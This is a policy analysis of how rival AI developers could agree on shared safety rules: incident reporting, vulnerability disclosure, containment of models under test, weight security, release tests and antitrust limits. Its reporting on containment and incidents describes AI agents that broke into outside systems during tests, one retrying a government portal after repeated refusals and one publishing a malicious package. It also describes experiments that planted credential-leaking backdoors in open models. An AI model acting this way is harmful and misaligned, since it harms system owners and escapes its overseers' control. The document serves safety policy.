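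In August, before the Accord, Zuckerberg announced that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases met them. Mediafax's *Zuckerberg se opune ideii de a încetini dezvoltarea AI* reports that Meta uses independent evaluators for several parts of its AI systems, and that Zuckerberg described this as a standard other laboratories could adopt. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written that alignment (making a model reliably do what people intend) could become "the gating factor for scaling". A forum could ask Meta to publish its release criteria and let an outsider check whether the board applied them. Meta may be slow to agree. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June the White House was still urging Meta to join a voluntary review of models that OpenAI and Google had already joined.

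### Nvidia

Huang argues that open models strengthen security because defenders can inspect them, adapt them and run them on their own machines. He does not ask closed developers to change their business. In his post introducing the letter, which State of AI reproduces, he wrote that the world needs both open and closed frontier models. He is less flexible about pace. At a Salesforce conference in September, he said that companies should pause if they find their products unsafe but otherwise "run as fast as they can". He saw no need for new laws or an industry-wide slowdown.

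Hugging Face's experience with GLM 5.2 supports the first part of this argument, since a capable open model did help defenders. It doesn't support the second part, because defenders can use an existing open model even if the next closed one arrives six months later.

However, a slowdown would threaten Nvidia's chip sales, which open weights could increase by spreading the use of AI (Shepard, 2026). Nvidia may also want many independent users of AI because its largest customers are trying to depend on it less, while a hospital or bank that runs an open model will probably never design a chip. In August Nolan reported that Anthropic was hiring a team to design its own chips, that OpenAI had unveiled one in June, and that Meta was developing its own.

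Nvidia should find containment rules fairly easy to accept, because the developers of the strongest models would bear most of the cost and customers who trust AI agents will buy more hardware to run them. Nvidia would be much more likely to leave the forum over limits on chip sales, which are Anthropic's first priority.

### Anthropic

Amodei accepted much of the letter. In the statement Anthropic published, he agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for some uses, increase competition. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also agreed that targeted legal and commercial measures were the right response to improper distillation. But he disputed the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as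 likely, especially in biology.

The signatories were more careful than Amodei made them sound. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and that open models improve defence. They didn't compare how much open models help defenders with how much they help attackers, and offered no evidence on it. Amodei was right that this comparison matters, but he had no decisive evidence either, so he wanted to settle the question for each model by testing it before release.

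Besides those tests, he wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and crack down on large-scale distillation. He mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, whether or not it published the weights. His second concern was the misuse of open models.

Limits on chips and distillation would also help Anthropic's business, because they would make it harder to build Chinese open models, which now do some of the kind of coding work that has driven its growth. The Next Web quotes Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese open-model developer 01.AI, who found it "far more interesting" to see who had not signed. Lee has a commercial interest too. Amodei admitted that a ban on Chinese open models would shield American companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. His opposition to the ban, which would have been the most direct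 form of protection, is at least consistent with that.

Anthropic could also lose from a slowdown, though perhaps less than it seems. Amodei said in September that companies get only 5% or 10% of the value that today's AI could provide even if development froze. If he is right, a company that already sells a strong model could keep growing for some time without a better one, but this would help a company that is still trying to catch up much less.

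A forum could give Anthropic a common test for open and closed models. In return, Anthropic would have to accept the publication of models that pass. Amodei has nearly conceded this. He wants to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, and has pointed to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that could make open weights safer.

### OpenAI and Google

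OpenAI and Google earn money from closed models but have also published weights, so they could sign the letter without contradicting themselves. They probably found the passage on distillation hardest to accept, because it defends a technique that competitors can use to copy their models. But the signatories also called unlawful extraction from closed models a legitimate concern, which made signing somewhat easier for both companies to justify.

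OpenAI has the most to repair, and common rules could help it show customers that it has fixed the weaknesses behind the Hugging Face breach. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has called for formal safety standards and a federal regulator, ETV Bharat reports. Some of the pressure is internal. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among 1,324 employees of frontier companies who signed a public appeal in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research.

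Sharing information about incidents is particularly risky for OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers contain their agents and disclose incidents, and it plans to compel testimony, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. OpenAI's lawyers may worry that an honest report to a forum could be used as evidence. Without some protection for what members share, OpenAI could be the most reluctant member to speak, even though it has the most to teach the others.

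Google has more room to bargain. Hassabis supports both open models and an industry-wide standards body. Google also sells computing power to other developers, including Anthropic, so it would stand to lose less than Anthropic if customers moved from closed models to open ones, provided some of them ran those models on Google's machines. Google could plausibly mediate between open and closed developers, but its membership of SAFA's founding group makes that harder, since Meta would see it as one of the three companies writing the rules.

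### xAI

Musk has ties to both camps. He endorsed Amodei's essay on slowing down, but SpaceX signed the letter and joined Nvidia's alliance, and his AI company plans to publish model weights. His endorsement was three words, so it doesn't show which of Amodei's steps he would accept.

Musk's view of a regulator is uncertain, and his own idea, that leading companies inspect one another's models, would not require one. A slowdown that applied mainly to the companies ahead of xAI would suit it, but one that slowed xAI at the same rate would hurt it. A convener should ask Musk which kind of slowdown he meant before counting him as a supporter.

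### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies turn regulation to their own advantage, for example by seeking rules that their competitors can't afford to follow. David Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of attempting it in September. He wrote in a post that if their unreleased models were so dangerous, they should slow down, and that if they insisted on their preferred rules first, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (reproduced in The Tribune, *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*). He also objected to any approval process that replaced product liability, and to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

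Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that the public should be deeply suspicious of AI companies that call for new rules while seeking exemptions from antitrust law. Ferguson later joined the government's task force on AI, so a convener can expect officials as well as competitors to raise this suspicion.

Sacks's test can't distinguish a cynical company from a sincere one. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would refuse to slow down alone, but so would one that feared being overtaken by a less careful rival. The two companies have also done a little of what he asked, as both offered outside evaluators permanent access without waiting for a law. Stan reports that on 23 September Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, though he still called for common standards.

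The usual reply to Sacks is that the companies asking for rules would have to obey them too. Anthropic would have to obey its own draft federal bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes. The bill would require covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and submit to regular outside reviews. The framework behind the bill applies only to developers of very large models, and only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, so it would not cover most start-ups.

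The exemption is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that Anthropic wants to burden small competitors with paperwork. Larger companies would still have some advantage, though. If compliance cost $25 million a year, a developer that had just reached $500 million in revenue would spend 5% of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.05%.

Anthropic's bill would also give the company something in return for accepting the rules, because it would override some state laws on AI risk and limit when the government could block a model. The government could do so only when there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. In June the department restricted two of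 Anthropic's models with an export-control directive, but under the bill it would probably have had to go to court first.

A rule can also favour closed developers through what it requires, as Anthropic's recommendations for the industry can. If developers had to be able to withdraw a dangerous model within a day, Anthropic could comply by switching off access to Claude, but Meta could comply only by never publishing the weights. Meta is so rich that the content of a rule matters far more to it than the cost of the paperwork.

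The charge therefore has some merit, but the evidence doesn't show that the safety concerns are a pretext. For each draft rule, a convener can ask what every member would have to change right after adopting it. If only the companies that didn't write the rule would have to change, they have good reason to object.

### Developers outside the talks

AI Central makes the same charge against the Accord, although Meta and Nvidia signed it. The six signatories already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight. If Congress made the Accord law, smaller developers would have to build all of this from scratch. Congress could prevent that by exempting small companies, as Anthropic proposes. But the argument still shows that Meta cannot speak for every open-weight developer, because its interests on audit costs are closer to Google's than to a start-up's.

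Smaller developers already complain that the government settled its August testing framework without them. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials discussed it with only a handful of companies. Everyone else had to guess the thresholds and which "trusted partners" would get early access to the most powerful models. A small security company can lose business if a competitor is a trusted partner and gets months of practice with a model the small company can't use.

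*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the framework exempts American open-weight models. Even so, some of their developers fear losing customers to closed models that the government has reviewed, though nobody has yet shown that customers are switching.

SAFA's founders expect not to evaluate Meta or most open-weight developers in the first round, so these companies would at first save the cost of the tests. But governments or large customers could adopt SAFA's standards before open-weight developers have had any say in them. These companies may therefore want to help shape the standards well before they are willing to be evaluated.

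### Where each party might refuse or give way

In the table, "stated" means the company or its leader has taken the position in public. "Inference" means the position is a judgement based on the company's business and conduct.

| Party | Likely veto point | Possible concession |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Inference: a rule that lets rivals decide whether it may publish weights | Stated: its independent board approves release criteria. Inference: an outside auditor checks how the board applies them |
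| Nvidia | Stated: opposition to an industry-wide slowdown. Inference: any limit on chip sales | Stated: a company should pause an unsafe product. Inference: common containment rules for agents |
| Anthropic | Inference: an exemption from testing for highly capable open models | Stated: no ban on open weights, and no tests for less capable models. Inference: acceptance of open models that pass a common test |
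| OpenAI | Inference: incident reports that regulators or plaintiffs could use against it | Stated: permanent access for outside evaluators. Inference: confidential lessons from the Hugging Face breach |
| Google | Inference: a duty to share its computing infrastructure with rivals | Stated: support for an industry-wide standards body. Inference: a role for open-weight developers in writing its tests |
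| xAI | Inference: a slowdown that stops it from catching up, or a ban on publishing Grok's weights | Stated: inspection of models by other leading companies. Inference: inspection by independent outsiders instead |
| Smaller and open-weight developers | Inference: audits whose cost does not depend on a company's size | Inference: tests for any model above a published capability threshold |

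## Choosing an agenda that rivals can agree on

If the forum starts with rules that require little sacrifice from the companies, they can find out whether their rivals keep promises before anyone has to give up a product. Starting with limits on publishing model weights would give Meta a reason to leave immediately.

The forum can rank possible subjects by how much a company would lose to its competitors by agreeing to a rule, and by whether the rule would still do some good if an important developer stayed out.

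| Subject | Competitive cost of agreeing | Value if a developer stays out | Same rule for open and closed models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Low: embarrassment and some legal risk | High | Yes, if the duty falls on whoever runs the agent |
| Vulnerability disclosure | Low: mostly staff time | High | Mostly, but downloaded copies keep their flaws |
| Containment of models under test | Moderate: slower and less realistic tests | High | Yes, until release |
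| Protection of model weights | Moderate, and very high at the top level | Partial | Only until publication |
| Tests before release | High if a launch has to wait | Partial | Same danger threshold, different tests |
| Limits on release or pace | Highest | Low if the absent developer is close behind | No |

This order is a judgement, and not all the companies would share it. OpenAI might accept containment rules more readily than reporting rules because investigators are already asking about its incidents. Protecting weights is expensive, but a closed developer would spend much of that money anyway because the weights are its product.

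### Incident reporting

A reporting rule would require a company to tell someone, within a set time, when its AI agent gets into a system without permission. The company could still launch its products on schedule, and each report would help whoever reads it even if other developers send none.

The most detailed draft comes from Nvidia's side of the dispute. On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which is separate from SAFA, the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters and presents the text as a starting point for public comment.

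Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out the incidents members would have to report. These include an AI system entering someone else's system without authorisation, breaching confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects something is wrong. Members would also report certain near misses and preserve evidence such as the agent's prompts, tool use and credentials.

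A member would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. Where appropriate, it would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, and it would give an update on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

The draft also states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a developer couldn't withhold a report on the grounds that its model had mistaken a real company for part of a simulation. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend controls, which could include ready-made tests and detection rules. Government agencies could take part only as observers.

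The drafters took NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as their model. Pilots and others send NASA confidential accounts of things that went wrong, and NASA removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration, not NASA, regulates pilots, and it generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. SAFE has no such protection. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But OpenAI and Anthropic, which have had some of the most serious incidents to report, are not members of the alliance.

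Removing names would also achieve much less in AI than in aviation. An anonymous pilot is one of hundreds of thousands, whereas the forum might have six members. If one member reported that its agents had broken into a company that hosts AI models, everyone would know which member it was.

Another Nvidia executive, Justin Boitano, compared the software around an agent, which can record everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. In aviation, accident investigators rely on flight recorders, while NASA's system collects people's own accounts and leaves accidents to others. SAFE would combine the two jobs. A forum might do better to separate them, with a confidential channel for near misses and a firm duty to notify the victim of any actual break-in. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical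 industries, likewise discusses mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as tools with different roles.

The Linux Foundation intends SAFE to apply equally to open and proprietary systems. This can work only if the duty falls on whoever runs the agent, because Meta can't see what a copy of Muse Glimmer does when someone else runs it.

SAFE was still a draft a month later, in September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments.

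### A 72-hour deadline and the Medicare breach

The hard part of setting a deadline is deciding when it starts. OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website in June shows how much the starting point matters.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The agent got the portal's server to carry out its instructions, read parts of the program files and settings, and created a small test file.

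The direct harm seems to have been minor. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports the defence minister's statement that the portal held aggregated figures and no patients' medical histories. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent, and that OpenAI had not told his government until September.

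The agent got in on 18 June, American time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the access. (Australian clocks already showed the early morning of 19 June when the agent got in, which makes it 83 days there.) A 72-hour rule would have given these results:

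| The clock starts when | Start | Deadline | The notice of 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets in | 18 June | 21 June | 81 days late |
| OpenAI's staff record the breach | 12 August | 15 August | 26 days late |
| OpenAI decides it has enough facts | The company's choice | Three days later | On time if OpenAI chose 7 September or later |

OpenAI couldn't have met the June deadline, because it didn't yet know about the breach. A deadline that runs from the event would penalise companies for not reporting breaches they didn't know about, but it would also give them a strong reason to watch their agents. A deadline that runs from discovery is fairer but rewards companies for not looking, since OpenAI would have had no deadline to meet if it had never reviewed its old runs.

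A forum could get most of both advantages by also requiring members to search for break-ins. Suppose members had to review every agent run within 14 days and report any break-in within 72 hours of finding it. OpenAI would have had to find the Medicare breach by 2 July and report it by 5 July, 17 days after the access instead of 84. Reviewing that many runs would require automated monitoring, which would miss some incidents.

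"Discovery" also needs a definition, or companies will choose the last row of the table. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". A rule based on his advice would start the clock at the first reasonable suspicion.

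SAFE's rules would not have given OpenAI a fixed deadline for notifying Services Australia. The 72-hour limit applies only to notifying customers, and Services Australia was not acting as OpenAI's customer here. It was a third party whose website the agent had attacked, so OpenAI would have had to notify it "as soon as possible". Counting from 12 August, SAFE would have received a confidential report by 18 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI told the victim. The forum could set the same 72-hour limit for notifying victims.

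The rule should also specify who must receive the notice. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia first looked at the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator didn't hear about it until nine days after OpenAI sent it. A forum could keep a list of emergency contacts at governments and large companies, and count a notice as delivered only when a person has acknowledged it.

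Reporting rules are coming in any case. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* says that in November Australia announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly". CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says companies would have to report immediately. But according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the published recommendations only ask officials to consider deadlines and set no start date. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, in Australia and elsewhere. If rivals agreed on a workable reporting deadline now, they could offer it to several governments before each one wrote its own.

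### Vulnerability disclosure

The delay in the Medicare case also left a government server exposed. The agent had found a flaw in it, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it until September. OpenAI's staff knew of the breach for at least 29 days before they warned the agency. Whatever the forum decides about incidents, it can agree that a developer whose model finds a flaw in someone else's software must tell the owner.

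Security researchers already have a custom for reporting software flaws, called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maintainer privately and allows time for a fix, often 90 days, before publishing the details. A forum could make this a rule for flaws that AI models find in tests, in customers' work or by accident. Following the rule would take a developer some staff time, and a company that sells bug-finding services might prefer to save its best finds for clients.

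Capable models make it more useful to disclose flaws promptly, because they find them in large numbers. In October, Australian agencies took down and urgently patched several government websites after researchers abroad had used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, according to the Information Age report. The same models also shorten defenders' time to respond. GLM 5.3 can turn a Firefox fix that is public but has not yet shipped into a working attack, so maintainers need to ship a fix almost as soon as they publish it. A disclosure rule could call for the AI developer to send a tested fix with its report, which would save maintainers some time.

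The open-weight side has already endorsed this kind of work. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* commits the alliance to repairing and disclosing vulnerabilities, building on earlier Linux Foundation projects. OpenAI and Google use much of the same open-source software as everyone else, so they benefit from the repairs no matter who makes them.

Flaws in the models themselves are harder to treat alike across open and closed developers, because Anthropic can correct Claude for every user, but Meta can't correct copies that people have already downloaded. Tampering is also a bigger worry than jailbreaks for open-weight models. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to put a backdoor,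 hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears, in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. When triggered, the model disclosed a project's credentials. In a separate experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

In joint guidance covered by Help Net Security, Microsoft and Nvidia recommend that publishers cryptographically sign each model file so that users can check it is the one the publisher released. Behavioural tests can't replace this check, because a doctored model behaves normally until it meets its trigger. A signature can't show that the original developer was honest, a concern that researchers at F5 Labs have raised about Chinese models whose training data no outsider has seen. Still, a duty to sign releases and warn the public about doctored copies would be a small burden on Meta and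 Nvidia.

### Containment of models under test

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was the most damaging escape of the year, but other companies' models also escaped. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the Claude breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anthropic's Mythos 5 placed a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 escaped during a test that Irregular, an outside firm, had misconfigured.

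Google's case is less well documented. According to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report from bzh.life, a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. The outlet calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest breach may have happened a month earlier. Jose and Thomas confirm that Google, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that their agents entered outside systems.

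These companies compete on almost everything, but they share suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, to evaluate the cyber skills of earlier models. If a tester reuses a faulty set-up for several clients, the same mistake can let several rivals' models out of the test environment. Each client would find it hard to notice the pattern, since it sees only its own tests. A forum could require members to tell one another when a shared tester's set-up fails, and could write one checklist for all such testers.

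Misconfiguration caused both the Anthropic and the Meta cases, so the rule can start there. Before a test begins, someone who did not build the environment would try to reach the internet from inside it. If a company runs 1,000 tests a year and each has a 0.1% chance of an open connection, the chance of at least one open connection in the year is about 63%. If the check catches nine out of ten mistakes, that chance falls to about 10%.

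Some tests need the internet. The Medicare agent was researching public spending, and a test without web access would have shown little about how well it did this. For such tests, the rule could require software outside the model to control which sites the agent may reach and what it may do there. If the agent kept trying to get into a website after being refused access, the run would stop automatically and a person would review it. On Albanese's account, such a stop might have prevented the Medicare breach.

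Members of Nvidia's alliance have already published some of the tools. Nvidia lists its OpenShell, which restricts what an agent can access, and Amazon's Cedar, a language for writing rules about what an agent may do. Microsoft's RAMPART turns real incidents into tests that run again whenever the software changes. With a tool like RAMPART, the forum could recreate the route that OpenAI's agent took into the Medicare portal and have every member check that its own containment would block that route.

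The same rule can cover every developer, because a model is private during testing whether or not the company later publishes it. After publication, the responsibility moves to whoever runs the model. Meta could publish recommended controls with its weights, but it couldn't make anyone apply them.

The main drawback of stricter containment is that it slows tests, so a company that skips it may launch a few weeks earlier. But a developer that adopts it gets much of the benefit itself, since it avoids lawsuits, apologies and paused training runs. It therefore has reason to accept the rule even if a rival in another country does not.

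### Protection of model weights

A common rule against theft would set a minimum level of security for the computers that hold unreleased or closed weights. The usual reference is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo and colleagues published at RAND in May 2024. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack such systems and defined five security levels by the attacker that each should be able to stop:

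1. Amateurs
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. Criminal syndicates and a company's own insiders
4. Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies
5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states

Companies began to use the scale within a year. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended security levels for particular dangerous capabilities and aligned them with RAND's. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, which were meant to guard against sophisticated criminals rather than the most capable states. The top level still cannot be achieved, as Anthropic noted when it gave up its promise to pause.

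One of Anthropic's security measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. If a model's file is one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy it, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit would hardly affect ordinary users, because they receive only text.

A forum could realistically set its minimum at level 3. Criminals and insiders threaten every developer, and defending against them doesn't require secrets that only governments hold. Higher levels would need help from intelligence agencies, and rivals would be reluctant to show each other how they defend against spies. Members could agree on the level and each choose their own measures.

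This rule does some good even if some developers don't join, but it helps the public less than it helps members, because a thief can instead target a less secure developer outside the forum.

For open-weight developers, the duty would last only until they publish, but it is still worth having. Meta keeps its strongest models closed at first and may decide after testing that one of them is too dangerous to release. If someone stole that model in the meantime, Meta would no longer control whether it was released.

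### Tests before release

The open-weights letter supported rigorous testing, and Amodei wants tests for every sufficiently capable model. The two sides could therefore agree that developers should test models before release but still disagree about which tests a model has to pass.

A closed developer can test a model with its safeguards attached, because users will get it in that form. Published weights need a different test, because safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights, according to the Microsoft and Nvidia guidance covered by Help Net Security. Retraining a model, merging it with another or compressing it can also weaken its built-in protections while leaving its abilities intact. A test of the model as published therefore misses the altered versions that a criminal is more likely to use.

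The developer has to test what the model could become by removing its refusals, training it further on dangerous subjects, giving it suitable tools and then measuring its abilities. The developer should also leave a safety margin, because people will keep finding better ways to improve the model and nobody can recall the copies.

Suppose a forum sets its danger threshold at 60 points on some scale. An open-weight model scores 20 as published, 45 with its refusals removed and 55 after hostile training. The forum judges the model by the 55. If it expects later techniques to add 10 points, the model fails at 65, even though the published version looks harmless.

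OpenAI ran a test of this kind before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks. The resulting model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than the open-weight models of the time, but it did not substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI said these findings contributed to its decision to release the models.

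The study shows that a company can run a worst-case test on its own model and still release it, which should make it easier to persuade Meta to accept the idea. It is weaker evidence about safety, because OpenAI judged its own product, covered two fields and could try only the techniques it knew. The result also doesn't cover models released since then, which are far more capable. AISI, an outside evaluator, tested open-weight models in July 2026, but its results can't replace a worst-case test because it did not try to draw out the models' full capabilities.

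Comparing new models with existing open ones also has a flaw. If each new model may be slightly more dangerous than the best one already available, the limit rises with every release. Ten increases of 5% would raise it by about 63%, though each one would look small. A forum would need a fixed threshold as well as the comparison.

Meta could object that this treats its models more harshly than Anthropic's, since a closed model might score 70 without its safeguards and still go on sale because its filters work. The difference is justified only if the closed developer can keep its weights from being stolen, because a thief can remove safeguards just as a downloader can. The forum could therefore require closed developers to show that their filters work and that they meet the agreed level of protection against theft before they release a model that scores above the threshold without its safeguards.

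Nvidia's position leaves room for such a rule. According to the joint guidance, "weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk", which is compatible with testing every capable model against the same threshold. Nvidia has also called for "rigorous evaluation" of open systems. The companies will find it harder to agree on what happens when a model fails. Most of them could probably accept a test if failing it only led to a published result, whereas a test that blocked release would be a release limit. The public would also learn something about the forum's members from published results, even if some developers did not join.

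### Limits on release or pace

A release limit would require members to withhold a model with a specified dangerous ability, either for a set time or until defenders had prepared. A limit on pace would slow the development of more capable models. Under either limit, a company would lose sales or its competitive position, and neither limit would achieve much if a developer just behind the members didn't follow it. Talks about pace also raise competition-law problems that mostly don't arise with the other subjects.

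A single release limit can't work the same way for open and closed models. A closed developer can give a hundred vetted defenders access, wait a month, admit more, and stop if something goes wrong, while an open-weight developer makes a single, irreversible decision to release.

The developer can, however, postpone that decision. Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, and by August it was planning to publish the weights of a later version. A forum could adopt a similar sequence as a rule, with developers offering their most capable models only through their own services for, say, three months before publishing the weights. Meta could still publish its models, and it would first have three months of evidence about how people tried to misuse them.

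When Meta's model is at the frontier, a three-month wait would still serve a purpose, because outsiders trail by four to seven months and would not catch up before it ended. The evidence would be incomplete, though, because a patient attacker would wait for the weights.

Members could also agree in advance on events that would trigger a pause. For instance, a company might have to stop testing its most capable model if one of its agents broke into an outside system and the company couldn't explain how within a week. Signing such a rule wouldn't require any company to pause immediately, and each might think the rule more likely to affect the others. Incident reports would show whether a triggering event had occurred. Huang opposes an industry-wide slowdown but accepts that a company should pause a product it finds unsafe, so Nvidia would have less reason to object if the pause applied only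 to the company whose agent broke in.

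## Keeping the talks within competition law

Competition law (called antitrust law in the United States) limits what competitors may agree on, because customers rely on them to outdo one another. An AI developer may hold back a product on its own for as long as it likes, but if it agrees with a rival that both will hold back, the two may break the law, however good their reasons. The more effectively a security rule stops releases, the more it tends to resemble the agreements that courts punish.

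### What American law prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints.

Courts treat some agreements as illegal "per se". Rivals who fix prices, divide up customers or agree to limit output lose once the plaintiff proves the agreement, and they can't argue that their motives were good. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show substantial harm to competition. The companies can answer that the agreement also helps competition, for example by giving customers a better product, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

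An appeal to safety may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to compete for work on price. It argued that engineers who lowered their fees would do careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law allows no defence that competition itself is harmful. The usual case for slowing AI development together is similar, since it holds that racing makes developers careless. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a poll of competition experts, says the decision arguably stops courts from weighing safety gains against lost competition.

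The penalties are large enough to worry even Google. Customers can sue for three times their loss, and each participant is liable for the whole sum. If a delay agreed by the members cost customers $200 million, the customers could collect $600 million from any one member, and that member could not make the others pay their share. Executives can also go to prison in criminal cases, though prosecutors normally reserve those for price-fixing and similar conduct.

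### What European law adds

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its examples include agreements to limit or control "technical development", and an agreement between developers on the pace of AI development could fairly be described that way. American developers that sell in Europe have to obey it too, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for a breach.

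The Commission has already used this part of the article against carmakers, without needing to find that they had fixed prices. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an arrangement with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting it. The three had agreed on the size of the tanks for a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, and so avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required.

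Article 101 also has an exception for agreements that promote technical or economic progress. To qualify, the companies must pass a fair share of the benefit to consumers, impose no unnecessary restrictions, and leave real competition in place. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally raises no concern if anyone affected can help write it, the procedure is transparent, companies remain free to ignore it, and everyone has access to it on fair terms. A standard written by SAFA's three founders alone would not meet the first condition. That would not make it illegal, but the Commission would then examine its effects.

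The same guidelines are fairly lenient toward agreements on sustainability, and let companies count some benefits to society at large when justifying them. AI safety isn't among the guidelines' examples, so a forum that relied on the sustainability chapter would be testing a new argument.

### When participants steer a standard against a rival

Most safety standards are lawful even though they keep some products off the market. Two Supreme Court cases show how a standards body can still break competition law.

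The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a boiler code that most states had adopted into law. McDonnell & Miller dominated sales of a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. A small competitor, Hydrolevel, introduced a version with a time delay. Executives of McDonnell & Miller, one of whom was vice-chairman of the society's relevant subcommittee, met the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking whether the code allowed a delay. The society's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted the reply. It suggested that the delay was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable because its volunteers had spoken with its authority and the society was in the best position to stop them from abusing that authority.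 The society was liable even though it had gained nothing and its leaders had not approved the scheme.

*Allied Tube* (1988) concerned a vote by the National Fire Protection Association on whether its electrical code should accept plastic conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, as well as steel. An expert panel had approved the change. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and other steel interests then recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and paid more than $100,000 in fees and travel. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Allied Tube argued that it had followed the association's rules and that, because governments routinely adopt the code, its campaign was in effect lobbying, which the law protects. The Court held that companies may jointly petition a government, but that a private association of market participants is not a legislature,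 and that even full compliance with its rules was no defence.

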